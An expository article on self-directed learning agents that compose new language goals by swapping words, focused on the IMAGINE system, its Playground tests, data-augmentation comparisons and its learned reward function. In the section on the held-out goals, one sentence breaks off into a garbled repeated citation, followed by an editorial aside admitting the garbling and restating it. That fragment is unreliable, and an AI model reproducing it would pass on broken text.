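# Goals that self-directed agents recombine from known language, and whether they mean what people would mean

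## Agents that set their own goals in language

An autotelic agent is a learning program that represents, chooses and practises its own goals. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Some represent each goal as a sentence, such as "grasp red cat", and a few also make up new sentences by recombining parts of those they have received. Researchers at the French institute Inria and their collaborators published an early example, IMAGINE, in 2020. Such an agent has to judge for itself whether it has done what its sentence describes, and its judgement may differ from a person's.

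### One policy, many goals

In reinforcement learning an agent receives a state, which is a description of its current situation: where its body is, say, and what objects lie around it. It picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function turns that change into a number. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions. In its simplest form it is a function from states to actions, $a = \pi(s)$, and nowadays it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects as much reward as possible over time, that is, so that it maximizes the expected value of

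$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Normally an engineer writes one reward function and the agent learns one task.

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gives the policy the goal as a second input alongside the state, so that $a = \pi(s, g)$ and the agent can act differently in the same state depending on its goal. The reward has to depend on the goal too. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, therefore defines a goal as a pair: a compact code that the network takes as input (an embedding, in practice a list of numbers) and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. For a goal in words, the function is usually a yes-or-no test that returns 1 if the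 state satisfies the sentence and 0 if it does not.

A current example is *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the game-like world Craftax. A single policy receives its goal as text through a language encoder with fixed weights. It earns a reward of 1 only when it achieves the selected goal, and nothing for partial progress or for achieving other goals.

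Sparse rewards like these make learning slow. A common remedy is hindsight relabelling, in which the learning algorithm replaces the original goal with one the agent actually achieved. If the agent sets out to "grasp red cat" and ends up holding a blue dog, the algorithm can change the goal to "grasp blue dog" and train on the attempt as a success. This requires some way of telling which sentences a given state satisfies.

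In most of this work, people still specify the goals in advance, as *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes. An autotelic agent at least chooses its own goals. The survey by Colas and colleagues applies the term even to an agent that picks from a fixed list of goals with ready-made reward functions. More ambitious designs also learn to represent the goals and to test for success. Curiosity alone does not make an agent autotelic, because an agent rewarded for encountering surprising events may explore widely without representing any goal.

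### What a sentence can describe that a remembered picture cannot

An agent can get new goals from its own past experience. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) used a simple exploration policy to collect camera images, then trained a variational autoencoder on them. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can expand such a list back into an image. To set a goal, the agent draws a random list from the distribution that the network has learned. It then practises bringing the world closer to the corresponding picture, and its reward is the negative distance between the list for the current camera image and the list for the goal. Nobody has to name a goal or write a reward function by hand, and the method worked on a real robot arm.

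However, the network can learn only from old images. According to the survey, agents of this kind sample goals "within the convex hull of previously encountered goals". The convex hull of a set of points contains every point that can be made by blending them. A robot that has seen a puck at the left and right edges of a table might propose moving it to the middle, but probably not into a drawer that the robot has never opened. Even a goal that is close to past ones may be impossible. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) points out that the method assumes the agent can reach every encoded state from every starting point, which may be false.

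An image goal specifies one target point, whereas a goal in language, such as "find a red object or a wooden one", can leave nearly everything open. Sentences are also made of separate words, and *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes some forms of creativity easier in language than in perception. For example, one can turn a sentence about a growing lion into one about a growing cactus by replacing a word, without knowing what a growing cactus looks like, as one would have to in order to change a picture the same way.

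A recombined sentence is easy to produce, but it doesn't show the agent what success looks like. The contrast with image goals is also a little less sharp than the survey suggests. The outcome the sentence describes may be far from anything the agent has experienced, but a network still has to encode the sentence as a list of numbers, and those numbers may fall within the range of the encodings for familiar sentences. If they didn't, the agent would have little basis for pursuing the goal.

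### IMAGINE, and the children who talk to themselves

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents IMAGINE, a system in which an agent starts each episode by choosing a sentence as its goal. The agent acts under its policy for a fixed number of steps. A social partner, here a script that stands in for a human caregiver, then describes in words what the agent has done. Each description becomes a known goal, which the agent can pursue later. From the accumulated descriptions, the agent trains a reward function, a classifier of whether a situation satisfies a sentence, which it uses to train its policy. It also swaps words between known goals to compose imagined goals, sentences it has not received from the partner, and can choose these in later episodes. The partner never gives instructions or rewards. Before the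 agent has received any descriptions, it pursues random lists of numbers as goals.

An old dispute about children's speech motivates the design. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that small children accompany almost everything they do with remarks like "I'm drawing a hat" (reproduced in New Learning Online's *Piaget on the Language and Thought of the Child*). He called such talk egocentric because the child makes no real attempt to communicate, and he classed 44 to 47 per cent of the recorded speech of children in their seventh year this way. He believed that it served no useful function and faded around school age.

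The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in *Thinking and Speaking*, reports experiments that suggest the opposite. When he and his colleagues arranged for children who were getting ready to draw to find the paper, or a pencil of the right colour, missing, the share of egocentric speech almost doubled. One child worked out aloud that red pencil wetted with water would look blue. Another, aged five and a half, broke his pencil while drawing a streetcar, muttered "It's broken", then switched to watercolours and painted a broken streetcar after an accident. Vygotsky also found that such remarks at first marked the end of an activity or a turning point in it, then moved to the middle, and eventually to the beginning, where they served as plans.

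IMAGINE copies that shift almost literally. At the end of an episode, the partner says "You grasp red cat". The agent removes the "you" and can use the remaining words as a goal in a later episode. In the terms of the 2022 essay, this makes it a Vygotskian agent, which turns other people's language into a tool of its own, whereas a Piagetian agent's goals come only from its physical experience.

*Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015), a review of later research, finds that the evidence largely supports the link Vygotsky drew between self-directed talk and the difficulty of a task. It also finds that such talk has other uses, including pretence and language practice, and can last into adulthood. The experiments lend less support to IMAGINE's unusual step of recombining known language into new goals. The boy with the streetcar presumably had a fair idea of what a broken streetcar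 looks like, but an agent that composes "grow red cactus" from language it knows must still work out what would count as doing it.

### The Playground

Colas and colleagues tested the agent in their own simulated world, Playground, which they kept simple to separate goal imagination from the problems of vision and full natural language. The world is a flat square, and each scene contains three objects out of 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies (food and water). Every object is red, blue or green, and its shade and size vary between scenes. The agent is a small disc that can move around and open or close a gripper.

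The agent receives numbers, not camera images. They give its own position and each object's type, place, colour and size, along with how much all of these have changed since the episode began. Without the changes, it could not detect growth. None of the numbers encodes "animal" or "plant". Those categories appear only in the partner's sentences, and the agent has to learn from how the partner uses the words which types they cover.

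The language has three verbs. "Go" takes a zone, as in "go bottom left". "Grasp" takes an object described by colour, type or category, as in "grasp red cat" or "grasp any blue thing". "Grow" takes an object described in the same way, but the agent must bring it a suitable supply. Animals grow with food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. The grammar yields 256 achievable goals. Recombining their words also gives well-formed sentences that no behaviour can satisfy, such as "grow red lamp".

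The social partner has two jobs in this world. The first is to arrange the scene before the agent moves, using the sentence the agent has chosen and passed to it. For "grasp red cat", the partner adds a red cat. For a sentence that begins with "grow", it also adds a supply. It fills the remaining places with random objects so that the agent can discover other things. Colas and colleagues justify this help with Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of things a child can do with support from someone more capable.

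The scripted partner also describes the outcome. It uses the final state of the episode to produce every sentence in its repertoire that is true of what the agent achieved. If the agent ends the episode with a red cat in its gripper, it hears "You grasp red cat", and also that it has grasped a cat and a red thing. By default the partner is accurate, complete and always present. Because the descriptions are complete, the agent can treat any known goal the partner leaves out as not achieved.

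The scene-setting deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it gives the agent some help with its imagined goals. When the agent picks a sentence about growing a plant, the partner adds water to the scene as the supply, never food. The partner has interpreted the sentence correctly and built part of that interpretation into the scene. The agent can still go wrong, since food may appear among the random objects.

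### What the partner never describes

Colas and colleagues divided the 256 achievable goals into 192 for training and 64 for testing. The partner describes what the agent has done using only the training goals. In ordinary English, an agent that grasps a red cat has also grasped a red animal, but the partner never tells it so, because that is one of the test goals. The test goals fall into five groups.

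| What the partner leaves out | Example of a test goal | Test goals |
|---|---|---|
| The pairings "blue door", "red tree" and "green dog" | grasp red tree | 4 |
| The word "flower" | grasp red flower | 8 |
| "Grasp" together with the word "animal" | grasp any animal | 4 |
| "Grasp" together with "fly" (the insect) | grasp blue fly | 4 |
| "Grow" together with a type of plant, or with the words "plant" or "living thing" | grow any cactus | 44 |

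The table counts each goal once, even if it would fit two rows. The paper's main text describes the test sentences as new arrangements of familiar words, which is true of 56 of the 64. The other eight use the word "flower", which is new to the agent. More than two thirds of the test goals concern growing plants, so an average score over all of them mostly reflects how well the agent handles that one case.

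Even there, the partner may not be entirely silent. "Grow any red thing" remains among the training goals. According to the published grammar, a complete partner would give that description when a red cactus grows, although it could not mention the cactus.

What the split tests is systematic generalization: the correct handling of new combinations of parts that the agent learned in other combinations. An agent that has learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on a table shows it by grasping green objects straight away. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026)

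(The last sentence above came out garbled. The paragraph that begins "What the split tests" should read as below, and the section continues from there.)

The split tests systematic generalization, which is the correct handling of new combinations of parts that the agent learned in other combinations. For example, an agent that has learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on a table shows systematic generalization if it can grasp green objects straight away. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such goals as a remaining open challenge.

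Recombination is an imperfect guide even for an agent that does it well, because phrases with the same grammar can require different actions. The 2022 essay by Colas and colleagues gives the example of feeding a cat and feeding a plant, which are similar but shouldn't be done in exactly the same way. Playground has the same problem with "grow". An agent that has learned the verb from animals can reasonably infer that food will also make a cactus grow, but it doesn't.

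Suppose the agent chooses the goal "grow red cactus". The partner sets out a red cactus and some water but does not afterwards describe a cactus growing. The simulator has its own rule for what makes plants grow, which the agent cannot read. A person who heard the sentence would have some idea of what should happen, but the agent has only its reward function and its policy. Colas and colleagues argue in their survey that both give a goal its meaning, since the reward function defines what the world looks like once the agent has succeeded and the policy defines how to get there. But the agent learned both from other sentences. What fixes the meaning of a sentence it pursues that nobody has said to it?

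## How known sentences are recombined into new goals

An imagined goal starts as a string of words. IMAGINE composes it by swapping one word for another in known goals. The component that does this uses only the list of those goals and has no access to the scene, the reward function or the policy. Colas and colleagues call this the construction grammar heuristic, after a theory of language that has also shaped research on how children learn to talk.

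### Patterns with slots

In construction grammar, knowing a language means having a large stock of learned patterns. Goldberg (2003) defines a construction as a stored pairing of form and function. Constructions include single words, idioms, patterns with an open slot such as "I want a ...", and fully general sentence patterns. On this account, children first imitate phrases, then discover that several words can fill the same slot, and later learn more abstract patterns.

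In *The item-based nature of children's early syntactic development*, Tomasello reports that the vast majority of young children's early language follows concrete patterns tied to particular words. Researchers who credit small children with more abstract grammar point to remarks like "allgone sticky", which a child is unlikely to have heard from an adult. Tomasello agrees that the remark is evidence of some abstract knowledge, but not necessarily much, since the single pattern "allgone ..." would be enough to produce it.

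Children seem to use nouns in new ways more freely than verbs. In *Twenty-three-month-old children have a grammatical category of noun*, Tomasello and Olguin (1993) introduced four invented nouns to eight children aged 20 to 26 months during several weeks of play, and the children used them in ways they had not heard. *Twenty-five-month-old children do not have a grammatical category of verb* describes a similar experiment with eight invented verbs, in which children aged 22 to 25 months mostly kept each verb in the pattern they had heard. But the idea that every early verb is an island with its own grammar has problems. Pine et al. (1998) found little overlap between the words that children used as subjects of transitive verbs and those they used as objects, and they argue that a better theory would explain why some words become islands and others do not.

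If two words have ever filled the same slot in a sentence, the IMAGINE agent may exchange them anywhere. It does not distinguish nouns from verbs.

### The procedure

The *Supplementary Material* to the IMAGINE paper gives the heuristic as pseudocode. Once the experimenters turn imagination on, the heuristic runs after every episode on all the goals known so far.

1. The program keeps a list of templates, which starts empty, and compares each known goal with every template on it. The edit distance between two sentences is the number of words one must change to turn one into the other. A goal at a distance of two or more from every template becomes a template itself.
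2. When a goal differs from a template by exactly one word, the program records the two differing words as equivalent. "Grasp red lion" and "grasp red cat" make "lion" and "cat" equivalent.
3. If neither word belongs to a set of equivalent words yet, the pair starts a new set. Otherwise the program adds both words to every set that already contains one of them. When "grasp red lamp" comes along, "lamp" joins "lion" and "cat".
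4. The program then goes through the templates. For each word that belongs to a set, it substitutes the other members of the set one at a time, and each substitution gives a sentence.
5. It deletes the sentences that are already known goals. The rest are the imagined goals.

The heuristic generalizes further in its third step, where two words can end up in the same set without having appeared in the same sentence frame, because each shared a frame with some third word. The program also doesn't keep track of which frame made the words equivalent, so once "lion" and "lamp" are equivalent after "grasp red", they are equivalent after "grow red" as well.

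In other respects the procedure is conservative. Every imagined goal differs by one word from a sentence the partner has used. Imagined goals do not become templates, so the agent cannot take "grow green tree" and swap another word in it. A new sentence also cannot be longer than its template. Since agents discover all 192 training goals early on, the program soon produces the same list after every episode. Imagination would start again if the partner began using new words, but this never happens in Playground.

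Colas and colleagues describe the imagined goals as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike what the agent has met so far. In one of the paper's published reviews, the reviewer objects that this depends on how past experience is modeled, because a new combination of old parts may be ordinary under a good language model.

### A tree, a lamp and a red blue thing

In the paper's example, two known sentences are "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion". They differ only in the verb, so the agent treats "grasp" and "grow" as equivalent. Another known sentence is "grasp green tree", and replacing its verb gives "grow green tree", a held-out test goal that the agent can achieve.

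That is a verb swap, which the two-year-olds mostly avoided. A noun swap can produce the same sentence, by changing "grow green lion" to "grow green tree". The first is a known sentence, and "grasp green lion" and "grasp green tree" show that the two nouns can fill the same slot. Changing only a noun or a colour in a known sentence is enough to produce every achievable goal that IMAGINE imagines. The evidence about children's verbs therefore counts against the heuristic as a model of child language, but avoiding verb swaps would hardly change what the agent imagines.

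The heuristic produces "grow red lamp" in the same way, by changing one word of "grasp red lamp" or "grow red lion", although nothing in Playground can satisfy that goal. A person would see that growing makes sense for the tree and not for the lamp, but the heuristic treats them alike because the partner uses both words in sentences with "grasp" and never in sentences with "grow". Lamps are missing from the "grow" sentences because they cannot grow, while the experimenters held back the sentences about growing trees. The partner also describes both trees and lions as living things, which hints that trees can grow, but the program compares sentences only word by word and so cannot use the hint.

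Colas and colleagues do not see such goals as a problem. They regard "grow any lamp" as meaningful to people though impossible, and compare an agent that brings supplies to furniture to a child who tries to feed a doll. The comparison is fair for an agent that does not know which things grow. One of their reviewers asked what scene the partner sets up when the imagined goal is impossible. If the partner follows its usual rules, the scene will presumably contain a red lamp and something to feed it with.

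The nonsense comes from the word "any". "Grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" differ by one word, so "any" and "red" count as equivalent. Swapping them in a three-word sentence about a cat is harmless, because both words specify which cat. But the partner also uses a four-word pattern, "grasp any blue thing", where "any" and the colour have separate places. Replacing "any" with "red" then gives "grasp red blue thing". Every object in Playground has one colour, so no object fits the phrase, and the published rules don't specify what the partner should put in the scene.

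A construction grammarian would say that these are two constructions with different slots, and that we can infer little about what may fill a slot in one from what may fill a slot in the other. The heuristic uses slot-filling but doesn't represent the constructions that the slots belong to. It also handles only forms, whereas Goldberg defines a construction as a form paired with a function.

### The 136 imagined goals

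When Colas and colleagues ran the heuristic on all the training goals, it produced 136 new sentences. The published list divides them into test goals, grammatical but unachievable goals, and ungrammatical ones. The following counts show the unachievable goals by verb.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Test goals, all achievable | grow green tree | 56 |
| "Grow" with furniture or a supply | grow red lamp | 56 |
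| "Go" with a pair of directions that the grammar lacks | go center left | 12 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | grasp red blue thing, go top bottom | 12 |

The "go" sentences arise in the same way as the red blue thing. "Go top" and "go left" make "top" and "left" equivalent, even though the two words have different positions in "go top left".

Colas and colleagues judge a method of imagining goals by two numbers. Coverage is the share of the held-out test goals that the agent imagines:

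$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{test goals imagined}}{\text{all test goals}} = \frac{56}{64} = 87.5\%$$

Goal precision is the share of imagined goals that can be achieved in the environment. They measure both at the end of an experiment. By then the agent knows every training goal, so the only achievable sentences left to imagine are test goals. On the published list this gives

$$\text{goal precision} = \frac{\text{achievable goals imagined}}{\text{all goals imagined}} = \frac{56}{136} \approx 41\%$$

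The paper reports a goal precision of 45 per cent. Colas and colleagues do not explain this figure, but it may come from leaving out the 12 ungrammatical sentences, which gives 56/124. Leaving them out makes only a small difference, and Colas and colleagues use the two measures mainly to compare the heuristic with deliberately better and worse ways of imagining goals.

Measuring goal precision also requires somebody to decide what a sentence means before deciding whether it is achievable. The list of unachievable goals includes "go left top", because Playground's grammar has only "go top left" and so there is no official test for the reversed version. But most people told to "go left top" would head for the top left corner, which the agent can reach. Four sentences on the list are reversals of this kind, and counting them as achievable would raise goal precision to 60/136, or 44 per cent.

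The list also does not follow exactly from the pseudocode. Read strictly, the pseudocode should yield sentences that repeat a word, such as "grasp blue blue thing", but the list has none. Conversely, the list contains both "grasp red blue thing" and "grasp blue red thing", which require "grasp any blue thing" and "grasp any red thing" as templates. The pseudocode would not accept both templates, because they differ by only one word. Colas and colleagues presumably ran a slightly different program from the one they printed.

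All eight test goals that IMAGINE cannot generate contain the word "flower", which the partner never uses, even when the agent picks up a flower. More experience would not help, because the program makes new goals only by substituting words among sentences the partner has supplied. Colas and colleagues had to add the eight sentences by hand to make a version with perfect coverage. A language model that writes goals does not have this particular limitation, because it has its own vocabulary.

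The 87.5 per cent coverage is also less impressive than it sounds. Each of the 56 goals is one swap away from a sentence that the experimenters left in the training set, so a rule that tries every justified swap is bound to find them. It is harder to find them without also producing many unachievable goals, and the heuristic does worse at this, since 80 of the 136 goals it imagines are officially unachievable. According to the paper's main text, once the agent starts imagining goals, it chooses known and imagined goals with equal probability. It would therefore spend about 29 per cent of its episodes on goals that it cannot achieve, though hindsight relabelling still lets it learn about other goals from those episodes.

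### Recombining the sentence and its meaning together

Researchers in language processing use much the same technique to make extra training data. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) introduced a method called GECA, and Colas and colleagues cite its success as a reason to believe their heuristic could scale to more realistic language. Whether GECA's success supports that claim depends on a difference between the two methods.

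GECA divides a sentence into a fragment and a template, which is what remains when one takes the fragment out. Write $t/f$ for template $t$ filled with fragment $f$. Suppose the data contain

$$t_1/f_1, \qquad t_1'/f_1, \qquad t_2/f_2$$

and the words around $f_1$ in the first sentence are the same as the words around $f_2$ in the third. GECA then adds $t_1'/f_2$ to the data. From "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat daxed", it concludes that one can also say "the wug daxed". It does not produce "the sang daxed", because "sang" and "cat" have never shared a context. A fragment may have a gap in it, so that "picks ... up" can change places with "puts ... down", and a setting determines how many neighbouring words have to match.

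So far this is a more flexible version of IMAGINE's rule, but in most of Andreas's experiments each sentence comes with an output, and GECA treats the pair as a single sequence. SCAN, a standard test, pairs simple commands with strings of actions, such as "walk left twice" with "turn left, walk, turn left, walk." In one version, "jump" appears in the training data only as a command on its own. "Walk" also appears on its own, so GECA treats the two as interchangeable. It puts "jump" into longer commands and replaces walking with jumping in the matching action strings, so each new sentence comes with a proposed meaning.

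On that test, a standard neural network got none of the held-out commands right. After GECA added 395 examples to the original 12,620, the network got 87 per cent right. As Andreas points out, this result depends on only three training examples, the bare commands "run", "walk" and "look", which let GECA create new uses of "jump". Without them, GECA would have made no such examples and accuracy would have stayed at zero.

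Andreas also tried GECA on sentences without outputs, which is much closer to what IMAGINE does. The extra text it generated improved the predictions of next-word models by roughly 1 per cent on the usual measure. Andreas checked 100 new examples by hand in each setting. Among geography questions paired with database queries, 96 per cent were grammatical, and in 98 per cent the question matched the query. Among the sentences without outputs, 79 per cent were grammatical and only 51 per cent made acceptable sense. We cannot attribute the whole gap to the missing outputs, because the geography questions come from a narrow domain and the other sentences from Wikipedia, and GECA also used a looser test of shared context on the Wikipedia sentences. Even so, the large gains that Colas and colleagues appeal to come from examples with outputs, which IMAGINE's heuristic does not have.

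GECA can also produce nonsense. Having found "capital" and "area" in the same slot, it asked for the population of the area of the largest state, which is the population of a number. This is the same kind of error as the goal of growing a lamp. Andreas calls the underlying principle "obviously wrong" as a general claim about language. English has pairs like "récord" and "recórd", which would make many nouns and verbs interchangeable, and Mandarin has two words for "but", one of which can also mean "very". Andreas argues that occasional errors matter less than the shortage of data that the method relieves, and that a false example may do no harm if nobody asks the model about anything similar. An agent that acts on its sentences has less of this protection, because each impossible goal it chooses uses up an episode.

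### How much context should two words share?

GECA and IMAGINE both assume that fragments that have shared one context are interchangeable everywhere. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021) tested whether examples made on that assumption help a stronger learner, in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*. They took T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further with and without GECA's examples. On the "jump" test, where GECA had made a large difference, T5 scored 99.5 per cent without them. Over eight tests built from SCAN and the geography questions, adding GECA's examples raised the score on three and lowered it on five. On one of those five, which holds back most commands with "turn left", the score fell from 62.0 to 57.6 per cent. Qiu and colleagues attribute such losses to incorrect examples that GECA generates.

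Their alternative first learns a grammar. It starts with one rule for every training example, then replaces long rules with shorter ones that several examples can share, as long as this makes the grammar more compact without fitting the data much worse. For SCAN, it ends with 20 rules. Under one of them, a command of the form "X and Y" means the actions for X followed by the actions for Y. Because X and Y can themselves be complex, the method can build sentences of increasing depth, which GECA and IMAGINE cannot do. T5 trained on examples from this grammar scored at least 99 per cent on all the SCAN tests and beat GECA on every geography test.

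The grammar has only one kind of slot, so in principle any phrase can go anywhere. Learned probabilities for which rule fills which slot keep out most of the nonsense. When Qiu and colleagues ignored these probabilities and picked rules at random, the score on SCAN's test of longer commands dropped from 99.2 to 42.0 per cent. But on a set of calendar requests, where only eight training examples combined two subject areas, random picking scored higher, 63.1 against 51.6 per cent, because the probabilities had made the rare combinations too rare. A strict standard for context therefore excludes some of the novel combinations that recombination is supposed to provide, along with the nonsense that a loose standard would allow. IMAGINE uses a loose standard, requiring only a single shared frame as evidence.

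These methods all work on language without a scene. *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) is closer to IMAGINE's situation, because its agent has to carry out instructions in a grid of objects. When the agent can't yet follow an instruction, the system blanks out about a fifth of the words and a trained network fills the gaps, producing a batch of similar instructions. The system keeps the ones that look most like the training data. A second network then proposes actions for each of them in the current scene, and the agent uses these examples as a guide to the original instruction.

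In the test that combines "pull" with "while spinning" for the first time, 79 per cent of the new instructions were possible in the scene, but only 56 per cent were both possible and paired with the right actions. Even so, they raised the success rate from 22 to 80 per cent. When Spilsbury and colleagues dropped the step that keeps only the most typical instructions, success fell to 62 per cent. Proposed meanings can therefore be useful even when many are wrong, provided enough are right.

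IMAGINE could in principle imitate GECA, since it stores final scenes together with sentences that are true of them. It would take a scene in which a red cat has grown, change the cat to a cactus, and label the result "grow red cactus". The new scene would correctly show the goal achieved, but if the cat had eaten food, the altered record would show a cactus growing from food, which never happens in Playground. Colas and colleagues instead relied entirely on the reward function to interpret imagined goals.

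They do suggest a filter as future work. An agent could train several reward functions and discard the imagined goals on which their results differ. The idea is that separately trained functions will give the same results for a sentence only if its meaning follows from the sentences they were trained on. This would probably remove "grasp red blue thing". It is less likely to remove "grow red lamp", because the functions could easily all reward making the lamp bigger.

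## How a learned reward function interprets a goal it has never heard

Swapping words gives the agent only a new sentence. To practise "grow red cactus", it also needs a way to tell whether a red cactus has grown. IMAGINE uses the same reward function to judge this for known and imagined goals. The reward function never receives a labelled example for an imagined goal, so it has to generalize from other sentences.

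### Learning from what the partner leaves out

The agent pairs each of the partner's descriptions with the final state of the episode and stores the pairs as positive examples. It also stores that state with every known goal the partner didn't mention, as negative examples. If the agent ends up holding a red cat and hears nothing about a door, it records "grasp red door" as false of that state. Once the agent knows all 192 training goals, every episode gives it 192 labelled examples, most of them negative. To correct the imbalance, Colas and colleagues make a fifth of the training examples for each sentence positive.

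The method assumes that the partner mentions everything that applies. A parent who watches a child pick up a red cat and carry it across the room may comment only on the walk, and an agent that learned from this parent would record the sentence about picking up the cat as false. Colas and colleagues also tried a less talkative partner, which gives one true and one false description per episode. Agents that imagined goals then did about as well on the test goals as agents that had a complete partner but no imagination. But this partner still tells the agent explicitly what is false. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a partner forgets to mention things the agent did and the agent concludes that it didn't do them.

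The agent draws negative examples only from known goals, so it stores nothing about an imagined goal such as "grow red cactus". The partner never says when a red cactus has grown. If the agent counted that silence as a negative example, it would label every success as a failure, and the reward function would learn not to reward growing one.

### From a sentence to a yes or no

The reward function takes a state and a sentence and returns 1 or 0. It works in five steps.

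1. A sentence encoder, which is a recurrent neural network, takes in the words one at a time and produces a list of 100 numbers, $g$.
2. A single further layer turns $g$ into an attention vector $\alpha^g$. This has one number between 0 and 1 for every feature that describes an object and the agent's body.
3. For each object $i$, the agent assembles a list $s_i$ of all the features it receives about that object and its own body, including whether the gripper holds the object and how much each feature has changed. The program multiplies this list by the attention vector, entry by entry. Features with an attention near 0 disappear, and those with an attention near 1 pass through.
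4. A small network $f$ turns what remains into a score between 0 and 1. The same network scores every object.
5. If any object scores above 0.5, the reward is 1.

For a scene with three objects, this gives

$$R(s, g) = \mathrm{OR}\big(f(s_1 \odot \alpha^g),\ f(s_2 \odot \alpha^g),\ f(s_3 \odot \alpha^g)\big)$$

where $\odot$ is the entry-by-entry product.

The scoring network $f$ receives only the features that the attention vector lets through, not the sentence itself, and it has to apply the same rule to them for every goal. When Colas and colleagues inspected trained attention vectors, they found a counterintuitive solution. For a sentence about a dog, the vector suppresses the entry for dogs and keeps the entries for all the other types. A dog then leaves nothing, whereas a cat leaves a 1, which is evidence that the object is the wrong one.

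Take "grasp red tree", a test goal whose last two words the partner never uses together. Suppose the scene contains a red tree, a red cat and a green tree, and the agent finishes with the red tree in its gripper. Suppose also that the attention vector treats colour as it treats type, so that it suppresses the red part of an object's colour and keeps the green and blue parts. A red object with colour values (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) leaves 0.2 behind, and a green one with values (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) leaves 1.0. The real scoring network is more complicated, but a simple formula can stand in for it:

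$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad x = 10\,(h - m - c) - 5$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the gripper holds the object, $m$ is what remains of its type, and $c$ is what remains of its colour.

| Object | In gripper ($h$) | Wrong type ($m$) | Wrong colour ($c$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tree | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Red cat | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Green tree | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

One score is above 0.5, so the reward is 1. If the agent had picked up the green tree instead, that tree would score 0.01 and the red tree 0.00, so the reward would be 0. The network scores each object separately, so it can't combine the red tree's colour with the green tree's position in the gripper.

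In this design, handling a new sentence depends mostly on the encoder and the attention layer. They have learned from "grasp green tree" to suppress the entry for trees, and from "grasp red cat" to suppress the entry for red. If they can do both at once for the new sentence, the scoring network can proceed as usual.

### Five kinds of new goal

The reward function needs different kinds of inference to interpret the 64 test goals. The last column gives its results on these goals without training on any of them.

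| Example | What the reward function has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| grasp red tree | Combine a known colour with a known object | Good |
| grasp red flower | Interpret a word that the partner never uses | Poor |
| grasp any animal | Apply "grasp" to a category it knows from "grow" sentences | Good |
| grasp blue fly | Apply "grasp" to an object it knows from "grow" sentences | Good |
| grow any cactus | Apply "grow" to an object it knows from "grasp" sentences | Good |

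Colas and colleagues report the four good results after about 25,000 episodes. They measured these results on a fixed set of states collected with a different policy, and they warn that the reward function may behave differently on the states its own agent reaches during training.

"Grasp any animal" is harder to interpret than it looks because no feature marks an object as an animal, so the attention vector has to suppress ten separate types together. The reward function can learn which ten from sentences like "grow any animal", but it must apply the same grouping with a different verb.

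The "flower" goals fail because no training sentence contains the word "flower". Each word has its own input to the encoder, and training never adjusts the weights on the input for "flower", so they keep their random starting values. "Grasp red flower" at least includes "red", which the encoder has been trained on, but in "grasp any flower" the only informative word about the object is untrained. Colas and colleagues note that the agent would have to reason by elimination, inferring that the flower must be the one object it has no name for, but nothing in the network does this. In practice the failure matters little for IMAGINE, since the agent cannot imagine goals with a word it hasn't received.

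### What an F1 score of 0.64 means for the agent

To test the object-based design, Colas and colleagues compared it with a flat network that takes in the whole scene at once. They trained both as ordinary classifiers on 50,000 episodes from a trained policy, then tested them on states from other episodes.

| Design of the reward function | F1 on training goals | F1 on test goals |
|---|---|---|
| Object-based | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
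| Flat | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

F1 combines two measures of a classifier. Precision, $P$, is the share of rewarded states that really satisfy the sentence. (This is unrelated to goal precision, which is about whether imagined goals are achievable.) Recall, $R$, is the share of satisfying states that get the reward. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Accuracy would be misleading here because most states fail to satisfy most sentences. A reward function that always returned 0 would nearly always be right, but its F1 would be zero.

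An F1 of 0.64 is compatible with very different reward functions. If precision and recall are both 0.64, about one reward in three is a mistake and about one success in three goes unrewarded. If precision is perfect, recall is 0.47, so every reward is correct but about half of the agent's successes go unrewarded. If recall is perfect and precision is 0.47, more than half of the rewards are mistakes. Missed rewards slow learning, while false rewards train the agent toward the wrong target. Because a policy trained to maximise reward will return to whatever produces it, the share of false rewards during practice can rise well above the share on a fixed test set. Hindsight relabelling can also introduce false positives, because IMAGINE uses the reward function to find substitute goals that a past state satisfies.

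The published score doesn't separate the two kinds of error, and it varies a lot. If the ±0.22 is a standard deviation over training runs, as elsewhere in the paper, some agents' reward functions would have an F1 around 0.4 and others around 0.85. But the average includes the hopeless "flower" goals. If those eight scored zero and every goal counted equally, the other 56 would average 0.73. The object-based reward function is much better than the flat one, which was too inaccurate even on familiar goals to train a policy, but it isn't reliable enough for an agent to trust without question.

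### Why "grow" carries over to plants

Plants in Playground grow only with water, but before the agent practises any imagined goals, its policy responds to a goal of growing a plant by bringing food and water about equally often, as it would for animals. The reward function can still correctly judge whether that goal has been met.

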